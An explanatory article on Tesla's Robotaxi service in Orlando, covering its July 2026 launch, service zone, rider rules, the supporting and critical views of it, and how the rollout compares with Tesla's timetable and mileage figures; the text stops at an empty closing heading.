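# Tesla's Robotaxi service in Orlando

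## What Tesla launched in Orlando

On July 21, 2026, Tesla opened its Robotaxi ride-hailing service in part of Orlando, Florida. A passenger books through a phone app, and a car drives itself to the pickup point and then to the destination. The cars are the same five-seat Model Ys that Tesla sells to the public, and they run with nobody in the driver's seat and no Tesla employee aboard. Rides must begin and end inside a mapped service area, which at launch was just north of the city's international airport.

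Robotaxi began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 and reached Dallas, Houston and Miami before Orlando. Its main rival, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had been carrying riders in Orlando since February 2026. TBBW's *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Tampa* reports that Waymo ran more than 3,500 driverless vehicles across the United States.

### Robotaxis and levels of automation

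The lower-case word "robotaxi" means any taxi that drives itself. The usual scale for how much of the driving a car does comes from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere a person could.

At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road constantly and take over immediately if the software makes a mistake. Tesla sells car owners a Level 2 version of its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The company also gives some paid rides at this level, and its *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Rider Rules* describes them as "SAE Level 2 with a safety driver".

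At Level 4, the system does all the driving within stated limits, such as a mapped zone or certain weather. If something goes wrong, it has to bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a person. The Orlando rides fit this description, since they stay inside a mapped zone and nobody in the car is there to take over. When Waymo arrived in the city, ClickOrlando (2026) similarly distinguished the driver-assistance features in many consumer cars from systems designed to operate fully autonomously.

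The levels describe how a person and the machine divide the work of driving, not how well the car drives. A Level 4 car can drive badly, and a Level 2 car can be very safe if the person at the wheel is attentive.

A car with an empty driver's seat may still be supervised by a safety monitor or a remote operator. A safety monitor is an employee who rides in the car and can stop it or take over. In Austin in 2025, the monitors sat in the front passenger seat, and Carrier Management (2025) described a video in which one of them pressed a button to stop the car when a delivery truck ahead started to back up. A remote operator works elsewhere and can send the car guidance or, in some cases, drive it over a data link. Tesla used both at the start in Austin. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was watching the cars remotely as well as putting a person in the passenger seat, and according to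 InsideEVs, it had begun hiring remote operators before the launch.

Tesla calls its Orlando service "unsupervised", meaning that no employee rides in the car. Tesla staff can still talk to passengers through the car's microphone and speakers, and people may watch or help remotely.

### The announcement

Tesla announced the Orlando service in a one-line post on X dated July 21, 2026: "Robotaxi now in Tampa & Orlando!" The post, which Pulse 2.0 (2026) reproduced, included maps of the two zones.

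The announcement almost certainly came on Tuesday, July 21, although accounts differ on the day of the week. Reuters says Tuesday, while the Tampa Bay business magazine TBBW and *Tesla adds Robotaxi in Tampa and Orlando as Austin stalls* (2026), from the electric vehicle news site Electrek, say Monday. July 21 was a Tuesday, and the Electrek article also places the launch one day before an earnings report that it dates to Wednesday.

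That earnings report covered Tesla's second quarter. Investors were waiting for news of the service because much of the company's stock market value depends on robotaxis, as Sriram (2026) explained in *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service to Orlando, Tampa*. Tesla had aimed to open in Orlando in the first half of 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla confirms two new Florida cities for upcoming Robotaxi expansion*, but missed that target by three weeks.

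Early reports differed on whether the Florida cars carried a Tesla employee. Electrek wrote that Tesla's newer markets had typically opened with an employee monitoring from inside the car, and saw "no sign Florida is different". Electrek was inferring this from other cities and did not report a monitor in any Orlando car. EVANNEX's *Tesla adds Tampa and Orlando to its Robotaxi Service locations in Florida* states that no safety staff ride in the vehicles. BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Launches in Orlando and Tampa Just 18 Days After Miami* (2026) lists seven Robotaxi markets and names only the San Francisco Bay Area as having a monitor aboard. EVANNEX and BASENOR both sell Tesla accessories, so neither is neutral, but they address the point directly. WFTV's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Orlando, bringing a new driverless ride option* (2026) is less helpful because it describes cars "without a driver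 behind the wheel", which would also be true of a car with a monitor in the passenger seat.

The Bay Area is also why reports differ on the number of Robotaxi cities. Chloe Greenberg of *Orlando Weekly* counted six, including Orlando, all in Texas and Florida. BASENOR's count of seven includes the Bay Area.

### The service area

The Orlando zone follows two main roads, Semoran Boulevard (State Road 436) and Lee Vista Boulevard, through an area of homes, shops and light industry. EVANNEX describes its shape as irregular, between a rectangle and a trapezoid, and wider from east to west than from north to south. The zone extends south toward State Road 528, the Beachline Expressway. EVANNEX gives State Road 417 as the northern edge, but this appears to be a mistake, because that road passes to the east of this part of the city.

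The most important thing about the zone for most people was what it left out. FOX 35 Orlando's *Tesla expands driverless Robotaxi service to Orlando* listed the places where the cars did not pick up or drop off:

- the terminals of Orlando International Airport;
- Walt Disney World Resort;
- Universal Orlando Resort;
- SeaWorld Orlando;
- downtown Orlando.

The size of the zone is less certain. FOX 35 Orlando gave it as 25 to 45 square miles, and Greenberg attributed the same range to a post by Tesla on X. The text of the launch post does not give this range, so it must come from another post or from someone's reading of the map. FOX 13 News' *Tesla Robotaxi launches driverless ride service in Tampa* gives the same range for the Tampa zone, which has a different shape. Two measurements would be unlikely to match this closely, so the range may be a loose description of both zones.

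EVANNEX gives a much lower estimate, 12 to 20 square miles. The sentence names Orlando but appears under the Tampa heading, so it is unclear which city the estimate covers.

A square of 12 square miles would be about three and a half miles on each side, and a square of 45 square miles nearly seven. A figure around 25 square miles would fit Tesla's practice elsewhere. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's first Houston zone covered about 25 square miles. But Tesla has not published an exact area for Orlando, so the 25-to-45 range is best read as a rough guide.

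### How does a ride work?

A rider first downloads the Robotaxi app and signs in with a Tesla account, which anyone can create without owning a Tesla. The steps that follow come from *Robotaxi*, Tesla's public guide for passengers.

The app shows the service area on a map. The rider enters a destination inside it, checks the estimated fare and waiting time, and confirms. The app notifies the rider when a car is on its way and again when it is close. The car waits at the pickup point for seven minutes, after which Tesla may cancel the ride.

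Before getting into the driverless car, the rider should check that its license plate matches the one in the app. Once inside, the rider closes the door, fastens the seatbelt and taps "Start Ride". The app and the car's touchscreen then show the progress of the trip, and the rider can use either to change the temperature, move the seat or play music.

The Model Y still has its steering wheel and pedals, but passengers may not use them. The rider's main control over the driving is a "Pull Over" option in the app and on the touchscreen. According to FOX 13 News, it prompts the car to stop at the nearest safe location. Unlike with an emergency brake, the car may continue for some distance before stopping. A separate "Support" button connects the rider to a Tesla representative without ending the trip.

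Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* explains what to expect and do after a collision or an unexpected stop. If the car detects a collision, it is designed to stop in its lane, turn on its hazard lights and connect riders to customer support through the cabin speakers. If nobody in the car answers, Tesla calls emergency services. After a collision, riders should tap "Pull Over" if the car keeps moving, and leave the vehicle if they can do so safely. If the ride has only stopped without warning, Tesla tells them to stay inside unless a representative says otherwise.

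At the destination, the rider gets out, closes every door and can leave feedback in the app. A door left open may prevent the car from moving, and there is no driver to shut it. Tesla charges $50 for a moderate mess, such as spilled food, and $150 for a severe one.

Most of the conditions for passengers are in Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules*. The main ones are:

- **Booking.** The person who books must be at least 18 and must travel with any guests for the entire ride. Nobody may book for someone else, so a parent cannot order a car to bring a teenager home.
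- **Children.** Those aged 8 to 17 may ride with an adult. Younger children may not ride at all.
- **Seating.** The limit is three passengers, with a total load of no more than 800 pounds. The driver's seat must stay empty.
- **Animals.** Disabled riders may bring service animals. Pets are not allowed.
- **Conduct.** Tesla forbids smoking, vaping, alcohol, drugs and weapons in the car, along with any attempt to take control of it.

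An older version of Tesla's rider rules set the minimum age at 13. Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxis Go Family-Friendly* (2026) reported in March that Tesla had lowered it to 8. The accompanying adult must be a parent, a legal guardian or someone with authority to act for them. FOX 13 News gave the lower limit when the Florida services opened, so it applied in Orlando from the start.

Tesla also prohibits equipment that could record or measure how the car's technology works, and it may suspend riders who post material online showing someone breaking the rules or misusing the car. Ordinary ride videos do not obviously fall under either rule, and people publish them.

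### What Tesla did not disclose

Tesla did not say how many cars it had put in Orlando or the other new Florida city, or how many customers could use the service, according to Pulse 2.0.

How useful the service is depends on the number of cars. Five cars in a 25-square-mile zone would be a demonstration, and riders would often wait a long time or find nothing available, while a hundred cars would make it a transport service. The number is also needed to judge safety, because a month without trouble is weak evidence if only a handful of cars were on the road.

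Orlando probably did not open with a much larger fleet than Austin, where Tesla had been operating for a year, but this is a guess based on Tesla's other markets. According to Electrek, every market that Tesla had opened beyond Austin in 2026 had started small. The Texas fleets were still small in July, when Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that follows Tesla's cars, counted 17 unsupervised vehicles in Austin, four in Dallas and none in Houston, according to TBBW.

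Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* put the national fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles by December. The figure again comes from Robotaxi Tracker, which relies on public data and volunteer reports. It covers every market, and Orlando's share is unclear.

It was also unclear at first who could ride. TBBW, writing about Tampa, noted that Tesla had not said whether the service was open to the public or only to people with an invitation. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), by contrast, had said in February that the company would invite selected riders who had downloaded its app and add others over time. Robotaxi seems to have been open to anyone who signed up. Three days after the launch, Greenberg wrote that travelers could order a ride through the app and did not mention an invitation.

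### From July to December 2026

Reports of the Orlando service became scarce after the first week. The most useful later account is *Tesla's Robotaxi arrives in Orlando, but there's a catch for visitors* (2026) from Attractions Magazine, which covers theme parks. The magazine's staff published a video of their ride and updated the article on November 9. The updated article still described the zone as north of the airport and said Tesla had not announced service to the airport, Disney, Universal or SeaWorld.

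The broad outline of the Orlando service area had apparently not changed in its first three and a half months. Tesla may have made smaller adjustments, since it can redraw a boundary in the app without much publicity. It made large, public expansions in other cities. On October 26 Tesla extended the Houston zone as far as downtown, Lambert reported, and in early December it added two of Austin's northern suburbs. The launch post did not mention hours of operation, and it is not clear whether they have changed since.

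The best-known incident from the Florida launch happened in Tampa, not Orlando. One day after the two services opened, someone saw a robotaxi going the wrong way down a one-way street. Greenberg mentioned it in her article about Orlando, alongside earlier problems such as cars driving over curbs or braking abruptly, but she described no comparable case in Orlando itself. This is weak evidence of good driving, because her article appeared in the first week, the size of the fleet was unknown, and minor errors become public only if somebody films them or complains.

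Tesla has also been driving a different vehicle around the region, the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi with two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. In the November update, Attractions Magazine published a photograph of a gold-colored Cybercab with Texas manufacturer plates on Interstate 4 near Walt Disney World, close to Exit 65. The magazine said that others had been seen around Orlando, all still in testing and none available for rides.

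The location is some way outside the Robotaxi service area, on the main highway through the tourist district. Tesla may well be interested in serving the theme parks eventually, but testing a car on a public highway doesn't commit it to doing so, and it had not confirmed any Cybercab passenger service in the area. According to Kothari, the Cybercab was carrying riders only in Austin and Dallas on December 2. Miami was next, due to start on December 10.

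## Three views of the launch

Tesla held its second-quarter earnings call on July 22, 2026, the day after the Orlando launch. Analysts asked why Robotaxi was still so small, and executives answered by explaining the company's strategy.

Tesla and its supporters say the company is expanding slowly on purpose, to avoid hurting anyone, and that growth will speed up. Many financial analysts and journalists see a service that is late and too small to be of much use. Safety researchers and campaigners say Tesla has not shown that its cars are safe enough to carry people without an employee aboard.

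### Tesla and its supporters

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that 30,000 to 40,000 people die on American roads each year and that hardly any of those deaths make the news. But if a robotaxi injured even one person, he said, it would be reported worldwide and regulators would "immediately clamp down". According to the call transcript (Tesla, 2026), he said the company was expanding Robotaxi "as fast as humanly possible" while trying not to harm anyone, or even run over a pet.

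Musk's worry has a precedent. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, struck and injured a pedestrian in California. State and federal investigations followed, Cruise's operating permit was suspended, and General Motors eventually closed the business, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. If one crash can end a company, a few months of extra testing are worth the delay. Seth Goldstein, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, defended Tesla's caution on similar grounds in April, saying that "the stakes are very high", according to Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout* (2026).

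Musk described the remaining work as a "march of nines". A system that is 99% reliable fails once in 100 attempts, and one that is 99.9% reliable fails once in 1,000, so each added nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. His ideal was 99.999999%, or one failure in 100 million, though he did not say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else. He thought this work was the only thing really holding back growth.

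On this account, some of the service's faults come from caution. Musk said in April that the cars could get "paranoid" and stuck because Tesla had programmed them for maximum safety. They sometimes hesitated at railroad crossings, or kept driving in loops when construction blocked the road. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said on the July call that Tesla also had operational problems, which it wanted to fix before adding many more cars to its small fleet.

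Tesla also argues that its software can drive in places the company has not specially prepared for. Waymo makes detailed maps and tests extensively before it enters a new market, and Musk has criticized this approach, according to The Star's *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026). Tesla relies on cameras and a single AI driving system. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI software, said the results so far proved that cameras alone could provide "safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*.

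If the system is general, each new city should take less work than the last. Elluswamy expected the time needed to launch in a city to "trend towards zero", until Tesla could open entire states at once. The launch dates so far fit this prediction. Tesla took about ten months to expand from Austin to Dallas and Houston, and less than three more to reach Miami. The Miami service opened in a small area in early July (Chen, 2026, *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami*), and Orlando and Tampa followed within three weeks.

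This also explains why Tesla opened in Orlando when it had so few cars in Austin. Colin Langan, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked why the company did not build up one or two cities first. Elluswamy replied that Tesla wanted to prove, to itself and to others, that the same system worked in many cities with little effort in each. On this view, the handful of cars in Orlando tests the software in a new place, and the number of cars matters less.

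Elluswamy preferred to measure progress in miles, because a robotaxi can drive almost continuously while most private cars sit parked. Musk said the miles driven were growing by more than 10% a week. At 10%, mileage would double about every seven weeks and grow roughly 140-fold in a year. Elluswamy said Tesla was still "in the early part of the exponential", which made the growth hard for outsiders to appreciate.

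Lars Moravy, the vice president of vehicle engineering, said Tesla was also going city by city because local rules differ and it has to satisfy each set. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement earlier in the same call that reliability was the only real constraint.

Austin is the best example of a small zone becoming a large one. Tesla started there with a limited area around downtown and South Congress Avenue. The zone covered about 272 square miles earlier in 2026, 443 in November and 689 in early December, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article adds that enthusiasts could not always book a ride in some parts of the latest zone. Still, anyone who had judged the Austin service by its first map would have badly underestimated it. Supporters can reasonably argue that judging Orlando by its first map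 would be the same mistake, although its zone had not visibly grown by November.

Some of the strongest support outside the company has come from investors and stock analysts. When the Austin service began, Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush called autonomous driving a trillion-dollar opportunity for Tesla, and Cathie Wood's investment firm, ARK Invest, predicted that robotaxis could provide 90% of Tesla's profits by 2029. Both forecasts appear in DSHR's Blog (2025), which ridicules them. Wood later took a Robotaxi ride and called it "remarkable", apart from a $75 ticket that went to Tesla.

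Florida Governor Ron DeSantis praised Tesla's software in May 2026 and cited its low rate of major collisions, according to Tesla North's *Governor Ron DeSantis Admits Tesla FSD is “Top-Notch” as Cybercab Hits Florida* (2026). But his figures were for the supervised version that Tesla sells to car owners.

### Late and small

Critics of the rollout's pace start with Tesla's own promises. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) opens with Musk's July 2025 prediction that the service would probably reach about half the US population by the end of that year. In June 2026, the entire Robotaxi fleet was 59 cars in three Texas cities, while Waymo had registered more than 600 vehicles in Texas alone.

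Garrett Nelson, who covers Tesla for the research firm CFRA, told Bloomberg that the launch was "well short of even our very bearish outlook". He accepted that the technology was extremely difficult and that Tesla had good reason to fear an accident, but said Musk had been overpromising for well over a decade.

A small fleet also makes for poor service. When a Bloomberg reporter tried Robotaxi in Austin, waits were as long as 30 minutes and the app sometimes did not accept bookings. One car arrived but did not start the trip, and another dropped the reporter in an alley, where it briefly blocked a truck. CleanTechnica (2026) raised the question of whether Orlando and Tampa would have similar waits, and noted many complaints on X that the new zones were too small and had too few cars to be useful.

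Barclays analysts made perhaps the most damaging point, because it concerns the advantage Tesla claims over Waymo. They wrote in July that investors had expected Tesla to expand faster than its rivals, but that many now saw it as "somewhat 'slow'" (Kirkham and Sriram, *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*). A general driving system that needs no special preparation should spread quickly, so slow expansion would mean either that the system is less general than Tesla says or that something else is holding it back.

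Even analysts who like Tesla had said the Robotaxi rollout was slow. Morgan Stanley, which had been optimistic about Tesla's self-driving plans, wrote in April that Robotaxi was progressing more slowly than investors expected. The investment bank William Blair called the rollout "far slower than expected".

The number of unsupervised cars in the three Texas cities fell from 40 in May to 21 in July, just as Tesla was opening in Florida. Most of the drop was in Austin, which had 29 in May. These Robotaxi Tracker counts appear in Slashdot's *Tesla Robotaxis Go To Florida*, which summarizes a report in The Verge. The decline helps explain why critics were unimpressed when Tesla added two more cities.

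Some of these critics think the announcements were meant for shareholders. Tesla was worth about $1.48 trillion before the July earnings call, and its shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings, a price that makes sense only if robotaxis or humanoid robots become very large businesses. Musk has a personal stake too, since his pay package, which could be worth $1 trillion, includes a target of a million Robotaxis in commercial operation, according to Star-Telegram (2026).

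Tesla opened its Orlando and Tampa services a day before an earnings report, and Electrek commented that "the timing isn't subtle". Tesla had also announced its Dallas and Houston services just before the previous report. In *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026), Joann Muller of Axios wrote that the company "no doubt" wanted something to show investors.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, told Bloomberg in June that the Texas service seemed to be mostly a publicity move or a showcase for investors. He also criticized Tesla for offering its Bay Area rides through the same app, because people drive those cars and a Tesla lawyer had told California regulators that the software there needed a human driver.

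The timing suggests a motive but does not prove one, because a company hurrying to make up for a missed deadline might also have opened in late July. If Tesla was trying to lift its share price, it failed. The shares were down 13% on the afternoon after the call, and Kirkham and Sriram thought the Robotaxi update had probably contributed to the fall.

The complaint about size has weakened since then, because by December the national fleet was about 22 times as large as in June. In October, Musk declared victory over Waymo in Austin after Tesla drove more miles there for one week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles each week nationally.

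### Safety not shown

Safety critics argue that an employee in the car is the last protection against a software error, so a company should produce good evidence of safety before it removes that person. In their view, Tesla has not done so and therefore launched too soon, even though the launch was behind its own schedule.

Missy Cummings directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and used to work at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In May 2025, a month before the Austin launch, she told Axios that she would give no company in the industry more than a C for transparency (*Tesla's robotaxi plan attracts federal safety scrutiny*, 2025). Tesla published selected figures about its driver-assistance software, but some other companies had disclosed more. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, had shared the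 framework for its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and Waymo regularly released peer-reviewed research.

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, also has doubts about the whole industry. In a passage quoted in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026), he wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. This applies to Waymo too, but Tesla has far fewer driverless miles to judge from. Elluswamy's claim of "zero notable incidents" covered 380,000 unsupervised miles. *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*, from the little-known website Live in the Future, estimated that a human driver would have about a 35% chance of doing the same.

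Elias Martinez, who hosts the FSD Community Tracker, argued in July 2025 that the Austin service had not grown because it was nowhere near safe enough to run without safety monitors (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). Tesla has since changed the software and removed the monitors, so he was describing an earlier system.

Waymo, a competitor, has questioned Tesla's approach, clearly referring to Tesla without naming it. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo called the idea of developing a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it and sees how much is left. Similarly, software that performs well with an attentive driver may be a long way from performing well without one.

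The most outspoken critic is Dan O'Dowd, founder of the Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's driving software. O'Dowd has a commercial interest because he is also chief executive of Green Hills Software, which sells to carmakers that compete with Tesla. The company supplied software for a BMW electric car (Mihalascu, 2022, *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions*).

O'Dowd bases his case largely on demonstrations. In Austin in 2025, his group drove a Tesla running the latest public version of FSD past a stopped school bus while a child-sized mannequin crossed the road. The car hit the mannequin in all eight runs, according to Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests*. O'Dowd concluded that regulators should ban such software before it kills a child.

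The car failed all eight runs of the test, which is worth taking seriously even though an opponent of Tesla designed it. But the test used the software sold to car owners. Musk had said the robotaxis would run different software, though NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* noted that it was unclear how it would differ. The test therefore gives reason to ask how the Orlando cars handle school buses, but it does not answer that question.

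O'Dowd has also accused Tesla of hiding its faults. When Tesla was keeping the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential, he said the company was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is" (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). The descriptions have since become public (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*), so this complaint is partly out of date.

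### Where the criticisms conflict

Someone can think Tesla broke its promises without thinking its cars drive badly. Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law, told Bloomberg that he wanted Tesla to compete with Waymo and was disappointed that it had not. A safety critic could object to the Orlando launch even if Tesla had met every target.

The two criticisms also have opposite remedies. Langan asked what was stopping Tesla from putting hundreds of cars on the road. Doing that in July would have answered the complaint about size, but it would have exposed many more people to a system that safety critics consider unproven. Tesla would have missed its targets by even more if it had waited for the evidence those critics want. If they are right, Tesla deserves credit for some of its slowness.

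The criticisms support each other if Tesla chose launch dates to suit its earnings reports, because then safety testing did not set the pace and Musk's main defense of the delays is much weaker. Smith holds a version of both views. He thinks the fleet was small because Tesla was not confident in the technology. Musk similarly says that reliability limits growth, but he and Smith disagree about whether the cars were already good enough to drive passengers on their own.

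Four questions divide the camps:

- How late is the rollout, and why? Tesla's defense depends on caution being the real cause of the delays.
- Are cameras enough? If they are, Tesla has a cheaper system that it can take to new cities quickly. If not, adding cars will spread the problem.
- How safe are the cars? Supporters point to a clean record, and critics to the crashes and the small number of driverless miles.
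- Do the rules let outsiders check? Without independent access to the evidence, the public has to rely heavily on what Tesla chooses to release.

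## How far the rollout fell behind Tesla's timetable

Tesla opened in Orlando three weeks later than the company had planned in January 2026 and almost seven months later than Musk had suggested in July 2025.

Musk's forecasts were much bolder than most, so his missing one is weak evidence that the engineering went badly. But financial analysts with more modest forecasts were disappointed too. After July, however, Tesla's driverless mileage grew at least as quickly as its executives had predicted on the earnings call the day after the Orlando launch.

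### What Tesla promised

| Target | Date stated | Date due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a million robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | End of 2020 | None in 2020; about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| 1,000 cars in Austin | May 2025 | "Within a few months" | About 45 in February 2026 |
| Service for about half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Austin only, plus Bay Area cars with drivers |
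| Seven new metropolitan areas | January 2026 | End of June 2026 | Two on time, three in July, two not open by late November |

Musk made the 2019 forecast at an event for investors. He predicted that a software update would let cars customers already owned drive themselves, and that owners could add them to a Tesla ride network. No such update arrived in 2020. The current service uses a fleet that Tesla runs itself.

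He gave the figure of 1,000 cars shortly before the Austin launch. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) put the fleet there at about 45 the following February. Tesla may have reached 1,000 in Austin since then, though about a year late. In October it said that more than 300 Cybercabs were running in the city, and by early December it had registered over 1,000 in Texas, most of them for Austin and Dallas, according to IT之家.

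On Tesla's July 2025 earnings call, Musk said the service would "probably" reach half the US population and would quickly spread to California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, according to Bloomberg. By late January 2026, it was still confined to Austin, apart from the Bay Area cars with human drivers (Carscoops, 2026). Greater Austin has less than 1% of the US population.

Tesla was still far from its target in November 2026. By then it was running driverless cars in eight cities in Texas and Florida, whose metropolitan areas hold about 34 million people, or a tenth of the US population. That figure overstates the service's reach, because it includes everyone in greater Orlando, and the Orlando zone covers only a small part of that area.

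The target Tesla set in January 2026 was easier to check because it named Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. Service started in Dallas and Houston in April, well before the deadline. It started three days late in Miami and three weeks late in Orlando and Tampa.

Tesla clearly missed its timetable in Phoenix and Las Vegas. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) reports that Tesla listed both as "preparations underway" in July. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) included neither in its list of cities on November 19, and Tesla's main announcements in the first days of December concerned Austin and Miami. Tesla had meanwhile opened in Fort Worth and San Antonio, which were not on the January list.

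### The order of the launches

- **June 2025:** Austin, with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each.
- **Later in 2025:** the San Francisco Bay Area, with a driver at the wheel.
- **January 22, 2026:** the first Austin rides without a safety monitor.
- **April 2026:** Dallas and Houston.
- **July 3, 2026:** Miami.
- **July 21, 2026:** Orlando and Tampa.
- **By November 19, 2026:** Fort Worth and San Antonio.

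The gaps between launches became much shorter, but a company can launch in a city with very few cars. Tesla started in Dallas and Houston with only two vehicles, according to TechYes, a site that reposts technology news. S&P Global's *Tesla robo-taxi expands to Dallas and Houston amid safety concerns* described the zones as small.

The list of cities can therefore grow while the service barely expands, and something like this happened in spring 2026. Tesla's paid miles, which include rides with an employee aboard, reached about 2.4 million by the end of June, but Juurikas noticed that growth had slowed during the quarter. When Orlando opened, the service in Dallas and Houston had still not reached significant scale, according to 中财网's *特斯拉Q2财报前佛州两城推Robotaxi试点* (2026).

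### Small fleets and long waits in Texas

Robotaxi had only a few dozen cars for most of its first year. Around May 2026, according to TechYes, Austin had 22 unsupervised cars and another 29 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Dallas had five unsupervised cars and Houston had six.

That makes 33 unsupervised cars in Texas, counting 22 in Austin. Counting 29 in Austin instead gives 40, the May figure that critics cited to show the fleet was shrinking. Both accounts rely on Robotaxi Tracker, but one has probably swapped Austin's supervised and unsupervised cars. The number had still fallen to 21 by July, though the drop may have been smaller than critics thought.

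The small fleet explains some of the waits of up to half an hour that Bloomberg's reporter had in Austin during this period. Twenty-two cars in a zone of about 272 square miles would have been one for every 12 square miles.

Even so, if all 22 cars had been free and evenly spread, the nearest would usually have been two or three miles away by road, or about ten minutes' drive. A half-hour wait suggests that many cars were busy, charging or out of service. A larger fleet would not have prevented the reporter's stalled ride.

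Austin's supply has improved since then. The city had more than 300 Cybercabs in October and a 443-square-mile zone in November, or at least one car for every 1.5 square miles.

### How fast did the mileage grow?

Mileage measures growth better than the number of cities does. Tesla began removing safety monitors in Austin on January 22, in what Elluswamy called "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By the earnings call six months later, Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles.

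The total then rose quickly. Tesla announced on September 3 that it had reached 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The company's first Robotaxi safety report covered 4.99 million kilometers, or 3.1 million miles, up to October 18 (DoNews, 2026, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*). On December 2, Tesla announced that its cars had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles.

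| Period in 2026 | Miles driven | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 to July 22 | 380,000 | 2,100 |
| July 22 to September 3 | about 620,000 | 14,400 |
| September 3 to October 18 | about 2.1 million | 47,000 |
| October 18 to December 2 | about 6.9 million | 153,000 |

The last two rows are correct only if Tesla counted the same kind of mile throughout. Kothari pointed out that Tesla had not said whether the 10 million included supervised rides, or testing before the service began. 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) called them driverless miles, but it was relaying Tesla's announcement. The October total is also uncertain, because in a machine-written summary published by DoNews, the 3.1 million miles cover California, where Tesla's cars have drivers, as well as Texas and Florida.

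The 10 million miles seem to have been mostly or entirely unsupervised. In its best week up to late October, Tesla drove 558,000 miles without monitors, or about 80,000 a day. IT之家 reported that by early December the fleet was driving about 230,400 miles a day, nearly three times its rate six weeks earlier. That implies an earlier rate of just over 76,800 miles a day, close to the October unsupervised rate, so the December figure seems to count unsupervised miles too.

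If the daily mileage rose steadily from 80,000 to 230,000 over those 45 days, Tesla would have driven about 7 million miles in that period. Adding the earlier 3.1 million gives 10.1 million, very close to the total Tesla announced. Robotaxi had also driven about 2 million paid miles with an employee aboard by the end of June. If Tesla had included those miles, its total would have passed 10 million over a week earlier.

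This growth was faster than Tesla had suggested. In July, Musk spoke of growth of more than 10% a week, and Elluswamy expected the high rate to last through the rest of the year, according to Fox Business. Average daily mileage grew sixteenfold from 14,400 miles in August to December, or about 19% a week. At exactly 10% a week, it would have grown less than fivefold.

More cars and longer hours both contributed. Tesla extended its daily service to run from 6 a.m. to midnight, DoNews reported in October. From November 11, its Model Ys in Dallas ran around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

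### How much of this was in Orlando?

Tesla's safety report, updated weekly, includes figures for individual cities, but press coverage has focused on Austin and Dallas. Those figures still limit what Orlando's share could be.

Tesla's Robotaxis had driven 608,130 miles without monitors in Dallas by October 18, more than in any other city except Austin, according to IT之家. Orlando's total for its first three months must therefore have been lower.

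The weekly figures suggest a much smaller number. Austin accounted for 438,000 miles in the week ending October 18. If the national record of 558,000 comes from the same week, cars in all the other cities drove about 120,000 miles combined. Split equally between Dallas, Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando, that would be 24,000 miles per city. Orlando's total was probably lower, since Dallas was busier than the rest.

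At the December average of roughly 177 miles per car per day, around 20 cars could cover 24,000 miles a week, or about 3,400 a day. This is only a rough guide to the size of the Orlando fleet, but it would fit a service that was larger than a demonstration and still too small to affect the city's transport much. Orlando's share of the national total may have fallen since October, because Tesla put most of its new Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas.

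### The comparison with Waymo

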